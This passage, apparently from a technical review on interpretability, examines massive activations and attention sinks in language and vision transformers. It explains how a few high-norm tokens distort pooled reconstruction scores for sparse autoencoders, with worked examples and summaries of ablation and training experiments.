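Guessing would score about 40 percent on these tests, so the models with zeroed values performed no better than chance. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. Replacing the values with their means over 100 unrelated passages also did essentially no harm, even though it removed any information they might have carried about the input text.

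In a related experiment on the versions of DINOv2 with registers, Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced each register with its average vector in every layer. The largest model's accuracy stayed at 87.0 percent.

### Does removing the massive activation remove the sink?

In some trained models it does. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted the update that the first layer's MLP makes to the start token in LLaMA3 8B. The token kept an ordinary length, and the share of heads that treated it as a sink fell from between 85 and 100 percent to zero. (This places the origin in the first layer, whereas Shi and colleagues list layer 6 for Llama 3.1 8B, so the two methods don't agree about where the jump starts in this family.)

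The link is weaker in older architectures. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) tested it by holding the three coordinates with the largest values at zero or at their median throughout the network. The average attention on the start token fell from 0.675 to 0.049 in Llama-3-8B but did not fall in GPT-2 or Pythia. The loss more than doubled in all three models, while holding random coordinates fixed had little effect. The test used only eight passages.

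*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports the opposite result for GPT-2. Zeroing the key weights for the three coordinates with massive activations weakened the sink, while zeroing three random sets of key weights had almost no effect. This intervention changes only the keys, whereas the other changes the whole stream, but it is not obvious why that would reverse the result.

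Mao and colleagues also tried to control the sink through the gating channel in LLaMA-3.2-1B by overwriting the first token's value in coordinate 894. This token normally received 89 percent of the attention in the next layer. When they set the value to −7.5 or lower, its share fell to about 46 percent and the massive activations disappeared.

However, the sink stayed at about 89 percent for every value from −2.5 upwards, including the values found on ordinary tokens. Giving the first token an ordinary value in this one coordinate was therefore not enough to weaken the sink. The rest of its vector probably pushes the MLP in the same direction, which fits a trigger direction spread over several coordinates better than a single switch. The experiment does support the claim that pushing the channel far enough can turn off the massive activation.

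### Training models without massive activations

A model that has learned to rely on massive activations may fail without them even if another model could do the same job differently. To test whether models need them, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the recipe at a time. They counted an attention head as having a sink if a token in the first half of a 64-token passage received more than 30 percent of the head's attention on average.

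| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Normalize each sublayer's output as well as its input | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalize outputs, and only queries and keys at the input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Replace RMSNorm with a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Add a gate to each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
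| Compute the loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The standard arrangement, called pre-norm, normalizes a sublayer's input but puts no limit on the size of its output. Normalizing the output too cut the largest activation by a factor of seven, but attention sinks stayed almost as common. Replacing RMSNorm with a bounded function nearly removed massive activations and made sinks more common. Training only on later positions made the largest activation ten times bigger and sinks much rarer. None of these changes hurt perplexity.

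Sinks and massive activations can therefore exist without each other, although they usually occur together in ordinary pre-norm models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues interpret sinks as a substitute for a gate, because models with a gate that depends on the current activation hardly develop them. The size of the largest activation also varies with ordinary training choices, and doubling the training data halved it. Small differences in that column therefore mean little, but the drops to 92 and 153 are much larger than this variation.

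*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports a similar separation in pilot models. Replacing the plain running sum across layers with a weighted selection of earlier outputs reduced the mean largest value from 97.9 to 38.9 but did not reduce the share of attention on the sink.

### Why training makes the vector long

Long vectors may help during training even where attention doesn't need them. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) builds on the idea that a sink collects training gradients (the signals that tell the model how to adjust its weights) from all the tokens that attend to it. Normalization divides the gradient reaching a vector by the vector's root mean square, so a longer vector receives a smaller gradient. When McClendon and colleagues removed large coordinates one at a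 time, the gradient times the root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, so the whole vector's length seems to matter rather than any particular coordinate. Their test model had only 51 million parameters, and its largest coordinate was not much larger than the next few, so the result may not carry over to larger models.

They also found that weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step, limits how large massive activations become. The peak was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay strength, so quadrupling the decay roughly halves the peak. This agrees with a run by Sun, Canziani and colleagues in which switching off weight decay raised the largest activation to 12,275.

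Which coordinates carry the massive activations depends on chance, as with BERT's outlier dimensions. Three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed had no coordinate in common among their top three, so an index such as 1415 in LLaMA2-7B has no meaning of its own.

### Loosening the vector without removing it

Shi and colleagues thought that a first token with a nearly fixed direction might make attention less responsive to the text. Before attention, their method, WeMask, zeroes the first token's coordinates with the largest RMSNorm gains. They tested it on a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B without further training. Masking 10 percent of the coordinates raised the average over five benchmarks from 64.43 to 64.91, and masking 70 percent gave 64.63. Masking all the coordinates reduced the average to 37.89. The attention sink weakened but did not disappear.

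Accuracy depended heavily on which coordinates were masked. On ARC-C, a science question test, the unmasked model scored 86.7 percent and WeMask scored 87.5. Masking the same number of random coordinates gave 57.5 percent, and masking the coordinates with the largest activations gave 29.1. WeMask probably leaves the massive activations alone at moderate settings, because masking them would have caused a similar drop in accuracy.

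The gains are small, and in this comparison Shi and colleagues used the masking rate that scored best on each benchmark. When they applied WeMask to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B without further training, all five scores fell slightly. The experiments are evidence that the model depends on its massive activations, but they are weaker evidence that loosening the vector makes it more capable.

### What an explanation of such a token can tell a reader

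The middle-layer activation of a high-norm token depends little on the token's meaning. If an input to LLaMA2-7B starts with "Summer", that token's activation at layer 10 is nearly the same as for almost any other first word. The small remainder may still hold information about "Summer", but after normalization it is under 1 percent of the vector's length, so the next sublayers barely respond to it. An explanation that focuses on summer could be true of the remainder and still omit nearly everything the following layers use. It would be more accurate to describe the activation as the model's usual constant vector for a first token.

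Researchers often judge how much an activation matters by deleting it and measuring the damage. Deleting a massive activation does great damage, but this doesn't show that the token held crucial information about the text, because the model may need only the activation's usual constant value. Replacing the activation with its average over other texts can distinguish the two cases. If the model behaves as before, it needed the constant, and the details in an explanation of that particular text don't account for the damage.

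## How a few tokens take over averaged error

A reconstruction score usually covers thousands or millions of tokens, and high-norm tokens are rarely more than 1 percent of them. They can still determine the score, because the usual formula gives more weight to tokens with larger norms.

### Weight by squared length

Rearranging the formula for FVU shows how much each token counts:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{FVU}_t, \qquad \mathrm{FVU}_t = \frac{\|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2}{\|x_t - \bar{x}\|^2}, \qquad w_t = \frac{\|x_t - \bar{x}\|^2}{\sum_s \|x_s - \bar{x}\|^2}.$$

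Here $\mathrm{FVU}_t$ is the error on token $t$ divided by that token's squared distance from the mean, and $w_t$ is the token's weight. A token 50 times farther from the mean than another has 2,500 times the weight. The score is pooled, meaning that it sums the errors and the squared distances over all tokens before dividing.

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens whose mean is close enough to zero that we can treat each token's length as its distance from the mean. Of these, 999 have a squared length of 1, and a tool reconstructs each with a squared error of 0.2, so FVE on these tokens is 80 percent. The remaining token has a length of 50 and a squared length of 2,500. The squared lengths total 3,499, so this one token has 71 percent of the weight in the text's overall FVE.

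The ordinary tokens contribute 999 × 0.2 = 199.8 to the squared error, and the rest depends on the long token. If the tool reconstructs the long token almost perfectly, with a squared error of 2.5, FVU is 202.3/3,499 = 0.058 and FVE is about 94 percent. If the reconstruction has the right direction but half the length, it falls short by 25, its squared error is 625, and FVE is about 76 percent. If it has three times the length instead, it overshoots by 100, its squared error is 10,000, and FVE is about −191 percent.

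The tool's performance on ordinary tokens is the same in all three cases. A reader who saw only the 94 percent score would overrate the tool on nearly all of the text, while the −191 percent score alone would lead them to reject a tool that works fairly well on 99.9 percent of tokens. A pooled score can even hide complete failure on ordinary tokens. If the tool reconstructed the long token almost perfectly and returned zero for every other token, FVE would still be 71 percent.

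The score also depends on passage length, because many models have one outlier at the start of each passage. With the same SAE and the same nearly perfect reconstruction of the long token, FVE would be 98.9 percent on 128-token passages and 90.9 percent on 2,048-token passages. If the SAE instead reconstructed the long token at three times its true length, the scores would be −282 and −129 percent. Researchers use passages of such different lengths, so they can get different pooled scores from the same SAE if they keep the first token.

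### Other ways to average

The table applies several kinds of average to the same three cases.

| | Long token nearly perfect | Half its length | Three times its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long token's share of the squared error | 1.2% | 75.8% | 98.0% |
| Pooled FVE | 94.2% | 76.4% | −191.5% |
| One minus the mean of per-token ratios | 80.0% | 80.0% | 79.6% |
| One minus the median ratio | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
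| Pooled FVE, longest quarter of tokens | 98.1% | 75.5% | −265.6% |
| Pooled FVE, each other quarter | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The mean of per-token ratios averages $\mathrm{FVU}_t$ over all tokens with equal weight. It describes the ordinary tokens well here, but it barely changes when the long token is reconstructed three times too long. Tokens very close to the mean can also distort it, because their denominators are close to zero. If one of the 1,000 tokens had a squared distance of 0.001 from the mean and the usual error of 0.2, its ratio would be 200, which would lower the average score from 80 to about 60 percent.

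Some work trains on one kind of average and reports another. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains a single feature dictionary for several language models, minimizes the mean of per-token ratios, with each token's squared length as the denominator, but reports the pooled FVE. In the worked example, the training objective would be 0.1998, 0.2001 and 0.2038 in the three cases, so it would barely penalize errors in the long token's length, although the reported score would depend mostly on that length.

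Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, came across the difference between definitions by accident when he compared his scores with published ones that used a different definition. He was testing whether simple clustering, which replaces each activation with the centre of its nearest cluster, could match SAEs on the small model Pythia-70M. According to Heimersheim, the benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) and the training library SAELens both averaged per-token ratios at the time.

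He first found that clustering explained up to 90 percent of the variance, which only SAEs with more than 100 active features matched. Rescoring the same reconstructions lowered the clustering scores by about 3 to 8 percentage points, in one case from 80.4 to 72.0 percent. He then concluded that clustering performed about as well as basic SAEs but not as well as better ones.

Heimersheim also found that the two definitions gave roughly proportional scores for the SAEs he tested, although the ratio differed between layers 3 and 4, so either definition could rank the SAEs at one layer. He expects the scores to stay proportional when a tool reconstructs tokens near the mean about as well as tokens far from it. High-norm tokens are the most likely to violate that assumption, since tools often reconstruct them much better or much worse than the rest.

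The long token doesn't affect the median, but nor does almost anything else that goes wrong on fewer than half of the tokens. If the tool failed badly on 400 of the 999 ordinary tokens, the median would still be 80 percent.

Splitting tokens into quarters by norm shows which quarter has the low score, but a quarter is too coarse to isolate outliers that make up one token in a thousand. In the third case of the worked example, the highest-norm quarter has an FVE of −266 percent, although 249 of its 250 tokens are at 80 percent.

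This may matter for the SAE that Naihin and Stambler trained on Qwen3-8B, which had an FVE of 0.77 overall but −184 on the longest quarter of tokens. They explain that they divided the error in each quarter by the variance within that quarter, and the variance within the longest quarter was small compared with the variance over all tokens.

The explanation is possible only if the longest quarter of tokens forms a very tight cluster. If both scores are pooled over the same tokens, that quarter's squared error can be at most 0.23 of the total variance, because that is the error for all tokens together. A score of −184 means that the quarter's error is also 185 times the variance within it. The variance within the quarter would then be at most 0.23/185, or about 0.12 percent, of the total, although the quarter contains the longest tokens. The gap between the scores would be easier to explain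 if they used different samples of tokens or different ways of averaging. Either way, −184 doesn't mean that the SAE fails on a typical token in that quarter.

A more precise approach is to score the outliers as a group, as *Beyond Semantics* (2026) does for SAEs on 12 image models. For DINOv2-B, FVU was 0.039 on all tokens and 0.001 on outliers, and the SAE used about 29 features on an average token but only 7 on an average outlier. Outliers had the lower FVU in all 12 models, although the gap was proportionally smaller in some, such as DeiT3-B (0.215 on all tokens and 0.101 on outliers). Including outliers in the average is therefore likely to make these SAEs look better than they are on ordinary patches.

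### Outliers also move the baseline

FVU compares a tool with the constant answer $\bar{x}$, and outliers change that constant too. Let a fraction $p$ of tokens sit at a distance $L$ from the centre of the ordinary tokens, all in about the same place, and let ordinary tokens have an average squared distance of $\sigma^2$ from their own centre. The overall mean then lies $pL$ away from that centre, and the average squared distance of an ordinary token from the overall mean becomes

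$$\sigma^2 + p^2L^2.$$

In the worked example the shift is only 0.05, small enough to ignore, but it can be much larger in a real model. Delisle and Tan counted about one outlier per 128 tokens at layer 7 of Qwen3-8B. If those outliers account for all the variance along PC1, which is 99.7 percent of the total, $L$ is about $207\sigma$. The mean then moves by about $1.6\sigma$, and an ordinary token's average squared distance from it is $3.6\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma^2$.

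A mean shifted by outliers can inflate a score even when both sums exclude the outliers. A tool with an average squared error of 0.2$\sigma^2$ on ordinary tokens has an FVE of 80 percent against those tokens' own mean and about 94 percent against the shifted mean. Anyone who filters tokens for scoring should therefore recompute the mean on the remaining tokens. Delisle and Tan define FVU with the mean of the training activations, so their baseline depends on which tokens the training set included.

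Some researchers divide the squared error by the sum of squared lengths, without subtracting the mean first. This sum is never smaller than the sum of squared distances from the mean, so the score is never lower. If ordinary tokens have a mean of length 2, a variance of 1 and a squared error of 0.2, the score is 80 percent with the mean subtracted and 96 percent without. However, Heimersheim found that forgetting to subtract the mean barely affected his results.

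*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) initializes the SAE's offset to the geometric median of the first training batch, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. The geometric median is more robust to outliers than the mean because it adds up distances without squaring them, so one extremely long activation pulls on it no harder than any other. The reconstruction score still uses the ordinary mean.

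The mean vector can also be the baseline for tests of a model's behaviour. *SharedSAE* replaces the activations at one layer with their reconstructions and measures how much worse the model predicts text. A score of 1 means that the model predicts as well as before, and a score of 0 means that it does as badly as when the mean vector replaces every activation. The mean vector contains only a small fraction of a first token's massive activation, and a model that depends on that activation may predict very badly without it. The baseline is then so poor that a mediocre reconstruction can score close to 1 if it preserves the massive activation.

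### Almost all the error in under one token in a thousand

*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) studied how long the information in an activation persists as a model moves through a text. Cagnetta and Acevedo used published SAE features as a stand-in for that information, so they needed to know how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations. Their five models were Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. The SAEs for Qwen3-8B came from the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs for seven Qwen models.

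At every layer they computed

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|x_t\|^2},$$

a pooled score without the mean subtracted, over 300 passages from each of two text collections, The Pile and WikiText. (They call it explained variance, and point out that it is really a fraction of squared length.)

A few tokens, including the first in every passage, had residual vectors ten to a hundred times longer than those of any other token. From the middle layers of Qwen3-8B onwards, some passages had a second outlier. In The Pile it was usually a digit, and in WikiText it was the first content word after a short opening token. Sun, Chen and colleagues similarly found that digits in LLaMA2-70B had massive activations only in certain contexts, such as dates and years.

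The SAEs reconstructed these long tokens badly. At layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error. A long token can dominate the total even when its relative error is small. At the earlier estimate of 207 times the ordinary length, a long token has a squared length of about 42,900 if an ordinary token's is 1. An error of 1 percent of that is 429, more than twice the combined error of 999 ordinary tokens at 0.2 each.

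Cagnetta and Acevedo therefore removed outliers before scoring. They first dropped the start marker for models whose tokenizer adds one. Then, at every layer of every model, they excluded tokens whose squared norm was more than 20 times the layer's median squared norm. The median is a good reference because a few huge values barely change it.

A squared norm of 20 times the median corresponds to a norm about 4.5 times the median, close to the lowest cutoff that Delisle and Tan tried. Cagnetta and Acevedo say the exact threshold doesn't matter, because a wide gap separates the two groups of tokens. Delisle and Tan found such a gap in the earlier layers of Qwen3-8B, but it was narrower at layer 30, so in late layers the choice of threshold can determine whether the filter has any effect.

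The rule removed at most 0.4 percent of tokens in the two Gemma models, Llama-3-8B, and Qwen3-8B, and at most 0.9 percent in Pythia-160M. It changed the score by less than 0.03 in every model except Qwen3-8B, where the excluded tokens accounted for most of the error. Pythia-160M lost the most tokens, yet its score hardly changed, so the number of tokens removed is a poor predictor of their effect on the score. In models with a start marker, the small change may understate the effect of outliers if the marker was removed before the comparison.

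With the outliers excluded, the score was above 0.7 at every layer of every model and above 0.8 at most layers. The lowest scores came from the Llama-3-8B SAEs and from the second half of Qwen3-8B. Cagnetta and Acevedo judged this good enough for their purpose, which is reasonable for a study of ordinary text tokens, but the score does not show how well the SAEs represent the start of a passage.

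For their main measurements, which did not involve reconstruction, they instead clipped the values in each passage and layer to the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles. This keeps every token but limits its extreme coordinates. When they repeated the analysis of Gemma 2 9B without clipping, the results were nearly the same. They did not report the same check for Qwen3-8B, where outliers had the largest effect on the reconstruction score.

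### Leaving the long tokens out

The most common precaution is to exclude special tokens, which mark the start of a text, the end of a text and padding. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's suite of SAEs for Gemma 2, excludes activations from these tokens from its training data. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* follows the same rule. *SAEBench* leaves them out of all its evaluations, and *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) adopts the *SAEBench* procedure.

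The practical reason *SAEBench* gives for this is that some SAEs, such as those in *Gemma Scope*, were not trained on special tokens. Scoring them on a start marker would test them on a kind of vector absent from their training data, and a pooled score would give that test enormous weight.

Excluding start markers works when the outliers are on the markers, as in Llama-3.1-8B. But massive activations often depend on a token's position, so excluding one type of token can miss them. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* joins its training documents with an end marker between them and cuts the text into sequences of 2,048 tokens. Most sequences therefore begin with an ordinary word or part of one, and excluding start markers doesn't remove these first tokens. The exclusion also does nothing at the start of a passage if the model's tokenizer adds no start marker.

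Dropping the first position, whatever token is there, fixes this problem but misses outliers later in the text. Filtering by norm is safer for models that have later outliers, such as Qwen-2.5-7B, because it doesn't require knowing in advance where the outliers are.

For *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team excluded activations with extremely large norms from SAE training to keep the reconstruction objective stable, following an earlier training library by Marks and colleagues. They found these outliers most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially on the first token. This exclusion probably explains much of the poor reconstruction that Cagnetta and Acevedo saw, since they tested the Qwen3-8B SAEs on tokens left out of training.

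Whether an outlier raises or lowers a pooled score depends partly on whether the tool was trained on outliers. High-norm tokens are nearly identical to one another, so an SAE trained on many of them can reconstruct them with very few features, as in *Beyond Semantics*. An SAE trained without them may get their norms badly wrong.

Scaling all activations by one constant does not remove the need to filter outliers, because it leaves the ratios between tokens unchanged. A token 50 times longer than the others still has 2,500 times their weight. *Gemma Scope* scales its inputs so that their mean squared norm is 1, and SAELens offers a choice of scaling methods. Outliers can also distort the constant. If the average in the worked example includes them, ordinary tokens end up with a squared length of 0.29 instead of 1.

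Normalizing each token separately removes the differences in length. The documentation of saev, a library from the OSU NLP Group for training SAEs on vision models, describes an outlier in the raw residual stream that disrupted training. Recording activations after LayerNorm suppressed the outlier, and training then worked normally. The documentation recommends this as a general practice. However, the SAE then reconstructs the normalized activation, so its score can't measure errors in the original activation's length.

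Filtering tokens by position or norm doesn't help with an outlier dimension that is large on every token. Such a dimension raises the median norm along with every token's norm, so no token stands out.

Filtering also excludes the tokens that the model may depend on most. Gao and colleagues found that the first position in a passage was by far the easiest for their SAEs to reconstruct according to normalized MSE. In most layers of GPT-2 small, activations at that position had norms more than ten times larger than elsewhere. Yet at the layers with these large norms, replacing the first token's activation with its reconstruction harmed the model's predictions significantly more than doing so at other positions. They suggest that the large activation matters for predicting other tokens, through its role in attention. A score that leaves out the first token therefore misses the position where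 a small relative error harmed predictions most.

The filtered tokens are also not a random sample, because in some models they include punctuation and common short words. A high score on the remaining tokens is weak evidence of how the tool handles the filtered ones.

Separating the two groups avoids having to choose between them. In their study of DINOv2, Varma and colleagues trained separate SAEs on ordinary patches, high-norm patches and register tokens, so errors on the high-norm patches could not swamp errors on the others. For an SAE that is already trained, the equivalent is to report one score for ordinary tokens, with their own mean as the baseline, and another for the outliers, along with the cutoff and the share of tokens above it. The outlier score needs a different denominator because high-norm tokens are nearly identical. Their variance around their own mean can be tiny compared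 with their squared norm, and dividing by it can turn a small relative error into a very negative FVE.

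## Right direction, wrong length

A reconstruction can have the wrong direction, the wrong length, or both. Cosine similarity measures only direction, but squared error depends on length as well, so a reconstruction with an excellent cosine similarity can still have an enormous squared error. A little algebra separates the error due to direction from the error due to length.

### Splitting the error into length and angle

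The squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction is

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|\hat{x}\|^2 - 2\,x \cdot \hat{x}.$$

Let $c$ be their cosine similarity and $r$ the norm ratio, which is the length of the reconstruction divided by the length of the original. The dot product then equals $rc\,\|x\|^2$, and dividing by $\|x\|^2$ gives the relative squared error of one token:

$$e = 1 + r^2 - 2rc = (r-1)^2 + 2r(1-c).$$

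The term $(r-1)^2$ is the error that would remain if the direction were perfect. The term $2r(1-c)$ is the error from the angle, and for a given angle it grows with the length of the reconstruction. For $c = 0.95$, an angle of about 18 degrees, the error depends on length as follows.

| Norm ratio $r$ | Error from length | Error from angle | Relative squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
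| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.095 | 0.0975 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| 9.5 | 72.25 | 0.95 | 73.2 |

A tool that always returned a vector of zeros would have an error of 1, so a reconstruction twice as long as the original is worse than no reconstruction, even though its direction is only 18 degrees off. The break-even length ratio is $r = 2c$, or 1.9 here. Reconstructions that are too short have smaller errors. Half the right length gives an error of 0.30, and if the cosine similarity is at least 0.5, no reconstruction shorter than the original does worse than zeros.

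FVU has the same numerator but divides by the squared distance from the mean activation, so its values differ from $e$ when the mean is large.

### Why training favours short reconstructions

Completing the square gives

$$e = (r - c)^2 + 1 - c^2.$$

For a fixed direction, the error is lowest when the norm ratio $r$ equals $c$, which is below 1 unless the direction is perfect. Shortening the reconstruction from $r = 1$ to $r = c$ hardly changes the error at $c = 0.95$, but at $c = 0.6$ it cuts the error from 0.80 to 0.64.

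Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and a tool can predict the first coordinate but not the second, which averages 0. Its best prediction is (3, 0), which has length 3 instead of 5. The norm ratio and the cosine similarity are both 0.6. A tool trained on squared error leaves out whatever it can't predict, which makes its reconstructions shorter.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measure length errors with a number $\gamma$. Dividing all of an SAE's reconstructions by $\gamma$ makes their average squared error as small as rescaling can make it. For a single token, $\gamma = r/c$. An SAE with $\gamma = 1$ is unbiased in this sense, but they point out that its reconstructions still have a smaller mean squared length than its inputs, unless they are perfect. A norm ratio slightly below 1 is therefore normal, and a ratio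 below $c$ is a sign of a real problem. (Because $\gamma$ pools squared lengths over tokens, a few long tokens can dominate it too.)

Many early SAEs produced reconstructions that were too short, a problem researchers call shrinkage. Their training objective included an L1 penalty, a term proportional to the sum of the feature activations, to push most of them to zero. If a feature's correct activation is $v$ and the penalty has weight $\lambda$, minimizing $(v - f)^2 + \lambda f$ gives $f = v - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, an activation that should be 1 becomes 0.5, and one that should be 100 becomes 99.5. The penalty shrinks weak activations by the largest proportion, so it can't explain large errors on high-norm tokens.

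Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that shrinkage got worse as the penalty increased. Their gated SAE applies the penalty only to the choice of which features to switch on, and its $\gamma$ was about 1. When they froze the directions of an ordinary L1 SAE and learned one rescaling and one shift per feature, the shrinkage disappeared, but most of the performance gap to the gated SAE remained.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a larger benefit from a more flexible correction. Re-optimizing only the activations of the features that an L1 SAE had chosen for each input raised those activations by nearly a quarter on average and closed 91 percent of the SAE's reconstruction gap. The two results are compatible, because refitting each activation separately can also make up for poor encoder directions. The same treatment did not change the average activation of a TopK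 SAE. TopK needs no L1 penalty, and Gao and colleagues list avoiding the penalty's bias toward smaller activations among its advantages.

Another way to deal with length is to remove it. If both vectors have length 1, then $r = 1$ and

$$e = 2(1 - c).$$

If the input and the reconstruction are both rescaled to a fixed length, as in the NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, squared error contains the same information as cosine similarity and can't detect a wrong length. Gao and colleagues rescale only the input, so their error still depends on the reconstruction's length.

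### Why long tokens can come out too long

Although squared error favours short reconstructions, some SAEs make their reconstructions of long tokens far too long. Naihin and Stambler attribute this to how the encoder chooses features. Leaving out the offsets, the score of feature $i$ is an inner product:

$$w_i \cdot x = \|w_i\|\,\|x\|\cos(w_i, x).$$

A longer activation raises the scores of all matching features by the same factor. If the encoder directions have length 1, a feature with a cosine of 0.02 scores 200 on an activation of length 10,000. A much better match, with a cosine of 0.6, scores only 120 on an activation of length 200.

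This matters most in SAEs that use BatchTopK, which shares one budget of active features across a batch of tokens. With an average of 80 features per token and 2,048 tokens in a batch, the SAE keeps the 163,840 highest scores, whichever tokens they belong to. Naihin and Stambler argue that high-norm tokens use a disproportionate share of this budget.

High scores alone would not make a reconstruction too long. If an activation doubles in length and the SAE uses the same features, their activations double as well, and the norm ratio stays about the same. The extra features are a more likely cause. Suppose, as a simplification, that the encoder and decoder use the same directions $w_i$, all of length 1, and that there are no offsets. Then

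$$\hat{x} = \sum_{\text{active}} (w_i \cdot x)\, w_i, \qquad rc = \frac{\hat{x} \cdot x}{\|x\|^2} = \sum_{\text{active}} \cos^2(w_i, x).$$

Each active feature lengthens the reconstruction along $x$. If 80 features, each with a squared cosine of 0.0125, add up to the right length, 760 such features add up to 9.5 times that length. On a real token, the additional features would match less well, and trained encoders and decoders have different directions, so this is only a sketch of how overshooting could arise.

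### Scoring features by cosine

To test whether the inner product was at fault, Naihin and Stambler trained SAEs that replace it with

$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\,\|x_c\|^{a}\cos(x_c, w_i) + b_{\text{enc},i},$$

where $x_c$ is the activation minus the decoder's offset, and $a$ and $b$ are learned. With $a = 0$ the score ignores length, and with $a = 1$ it is an inner product up to a constant factor. They tried one exponent shared by all features and a separate exponent for each feature. A further variant scores by pure cosine and then stretches the reconstruction to the length of the original activation.

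One experiment used 65,536 features trained on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B with 500 million tokens of web text, then split the test tokens into quarters by the length of their activation vectors.

| | Standard | Shared exponent | Exponent per feature | Length restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVE, all tokens | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| FVE, shortest quarter | 0.738 | 0.732 | 0.733 | 0.738 |
| FVE, second quarter | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
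| FVE, third quarter | 0.778 | 0.777 | 0.778 | 0.775 |
| FVE, longest quarter | −183.5 | 0.329 | 0.252 | −0.200 |
| Learned exponent | None | 0.26 | 0.08 on average | None |
| Single-feature probing accuracy | 66.7% | 80.8% | 81.3% | 78.3% |

The overall scores are almost identical, and so are the scores for the three shorter quarters. On the longest quarter, the standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times too long. A reference SAE that the *SAEBench* team trained independently did nearly as badly on that quarter, with an FVE of −136.

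The low score on the longest quarter is mostly due to errors in length. At $r = 9.5$, the relative squared error is 72 if the reconstruction has exactly the right direction and 91 if it is at right angles to the original. Naihin and Stambler do not report the cosine similarity between these activations and their reconstructions, so their results don't show whether the SAE got the directions right.

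Dividing by the small variance within the quarter makes the quarter's score more extreme. If every token in the quarter had a norm ratio of 9.5, dividing by the mean squared length would give a score between −71 and −90, which is still a failure but only about half as extreme. The overall score and the quarter scores also come from separate experiments, which may partly explain the gap between them.

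The variant with restored lengths gives some evidence about direction. All of its error comes from the angle, yet its FVE on the longest quarter was −0.20, compared with at least 0.738 on the others. Its directions were therefore far from perfect relative to the small variance of that quarter. The two variants with learned exponents did better but were also much less accurate on long tokens than elsewhere. (The norm ratio of the cosine variants on these tokens is unclear, because the paper gives 0.55 in one place and about 1.0 in another.)

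### What the cosine score changes

The probing accuracy in the table measures how well single features match concepts that people recognize. For each of eight text classification tasks, such as identifying a natural or programming language, it is the accuracy of the feature that best predicts the label. The cosine variants gained about 14 points on average over three training runs, mostly from a few tasks. Accuracy rose from 64 to 99 percent on natural languages and from 52 to 81 percent on programming languages, but hardly changed on categories of Amazon reviews.

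The gain came mainly from features that the standard SAE never learned. Naihin and Stambler found 8,661 features that appeared in both dictionaries, and using only those cut the gap from 14.9 to 2.0 points. Features found only in the standard SAE had 86 percent of their activations on the quarter of tokens with the highest norms. The average token norm across these features' activations was 9,689, or 48 times that of a typical token. This suggests that many of these features were responding to the high-norm outliers that Delisle and Tan found at the same layer.

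Long tokens also have larger gradients, so they might have had too much influence on the standard SAE's training. Naihin and Stambler tested this by giving long tokens less weight in the loss, which closed at most 6.8 percent of the probing gap. They also switched the scores of SAEs after training. Applying the cosine score to a standard SAE raised its probing accuracy from 69.4 to 76.3 percent but cut its FVE from 0.709 to 0.599. Applying the standard score to a cosine SAE lowered both. The score used after training therefore affects which features seem meaningful, but reconstruction suffers unless the SAE was trained with that score.

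BatchTopK's shared budget explains only part of the cosine score's gain. When each token has its own budget, an activation's length can't change the ranking of its features, yet the cosine score still raised probing accuracy by 5 to 7 points. The gain under BatchTopK was 11.8 points in the same series of shorter runs.

The new score does not make individual features easier to understand. A language model judged about 20 percent of the features interpretable in both kinds of SAE. The probing gain was smaller on Gemma-2-2B, at 3.4 points, and the advantage disappeared in the deep layers of three models that use LayerNorm. Naihin and Stambler suggest that LayerNorm lets some information about length through. They have not tested this, and LayerNorm's output, like RMSNorm's, does not change when the whole vector is rescaled.

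### Does the model use length?

How much a wrong length matters depends on whether the model uses length. Normalization suggests that it hardly does, as does the finding that swapping directions had 219 times the effect of swapping lengths in Qwen3-8B. But that ratio depends heavily on the test. Naihin and Stambler ran the swap at three layers and found ratios from 87 to 2,560. When they instead compared replacing the direction with a random one to rescaling the length to between 0.5 and 5 times the original, the ratio was only 2.2 at layer 9, 3.5 at layer 18 and 11.6 at layer 27. Two ordinary tokens usually have similar lengths but quite different directions, so swapping their directions is a much bigger change than swapping their lengths.

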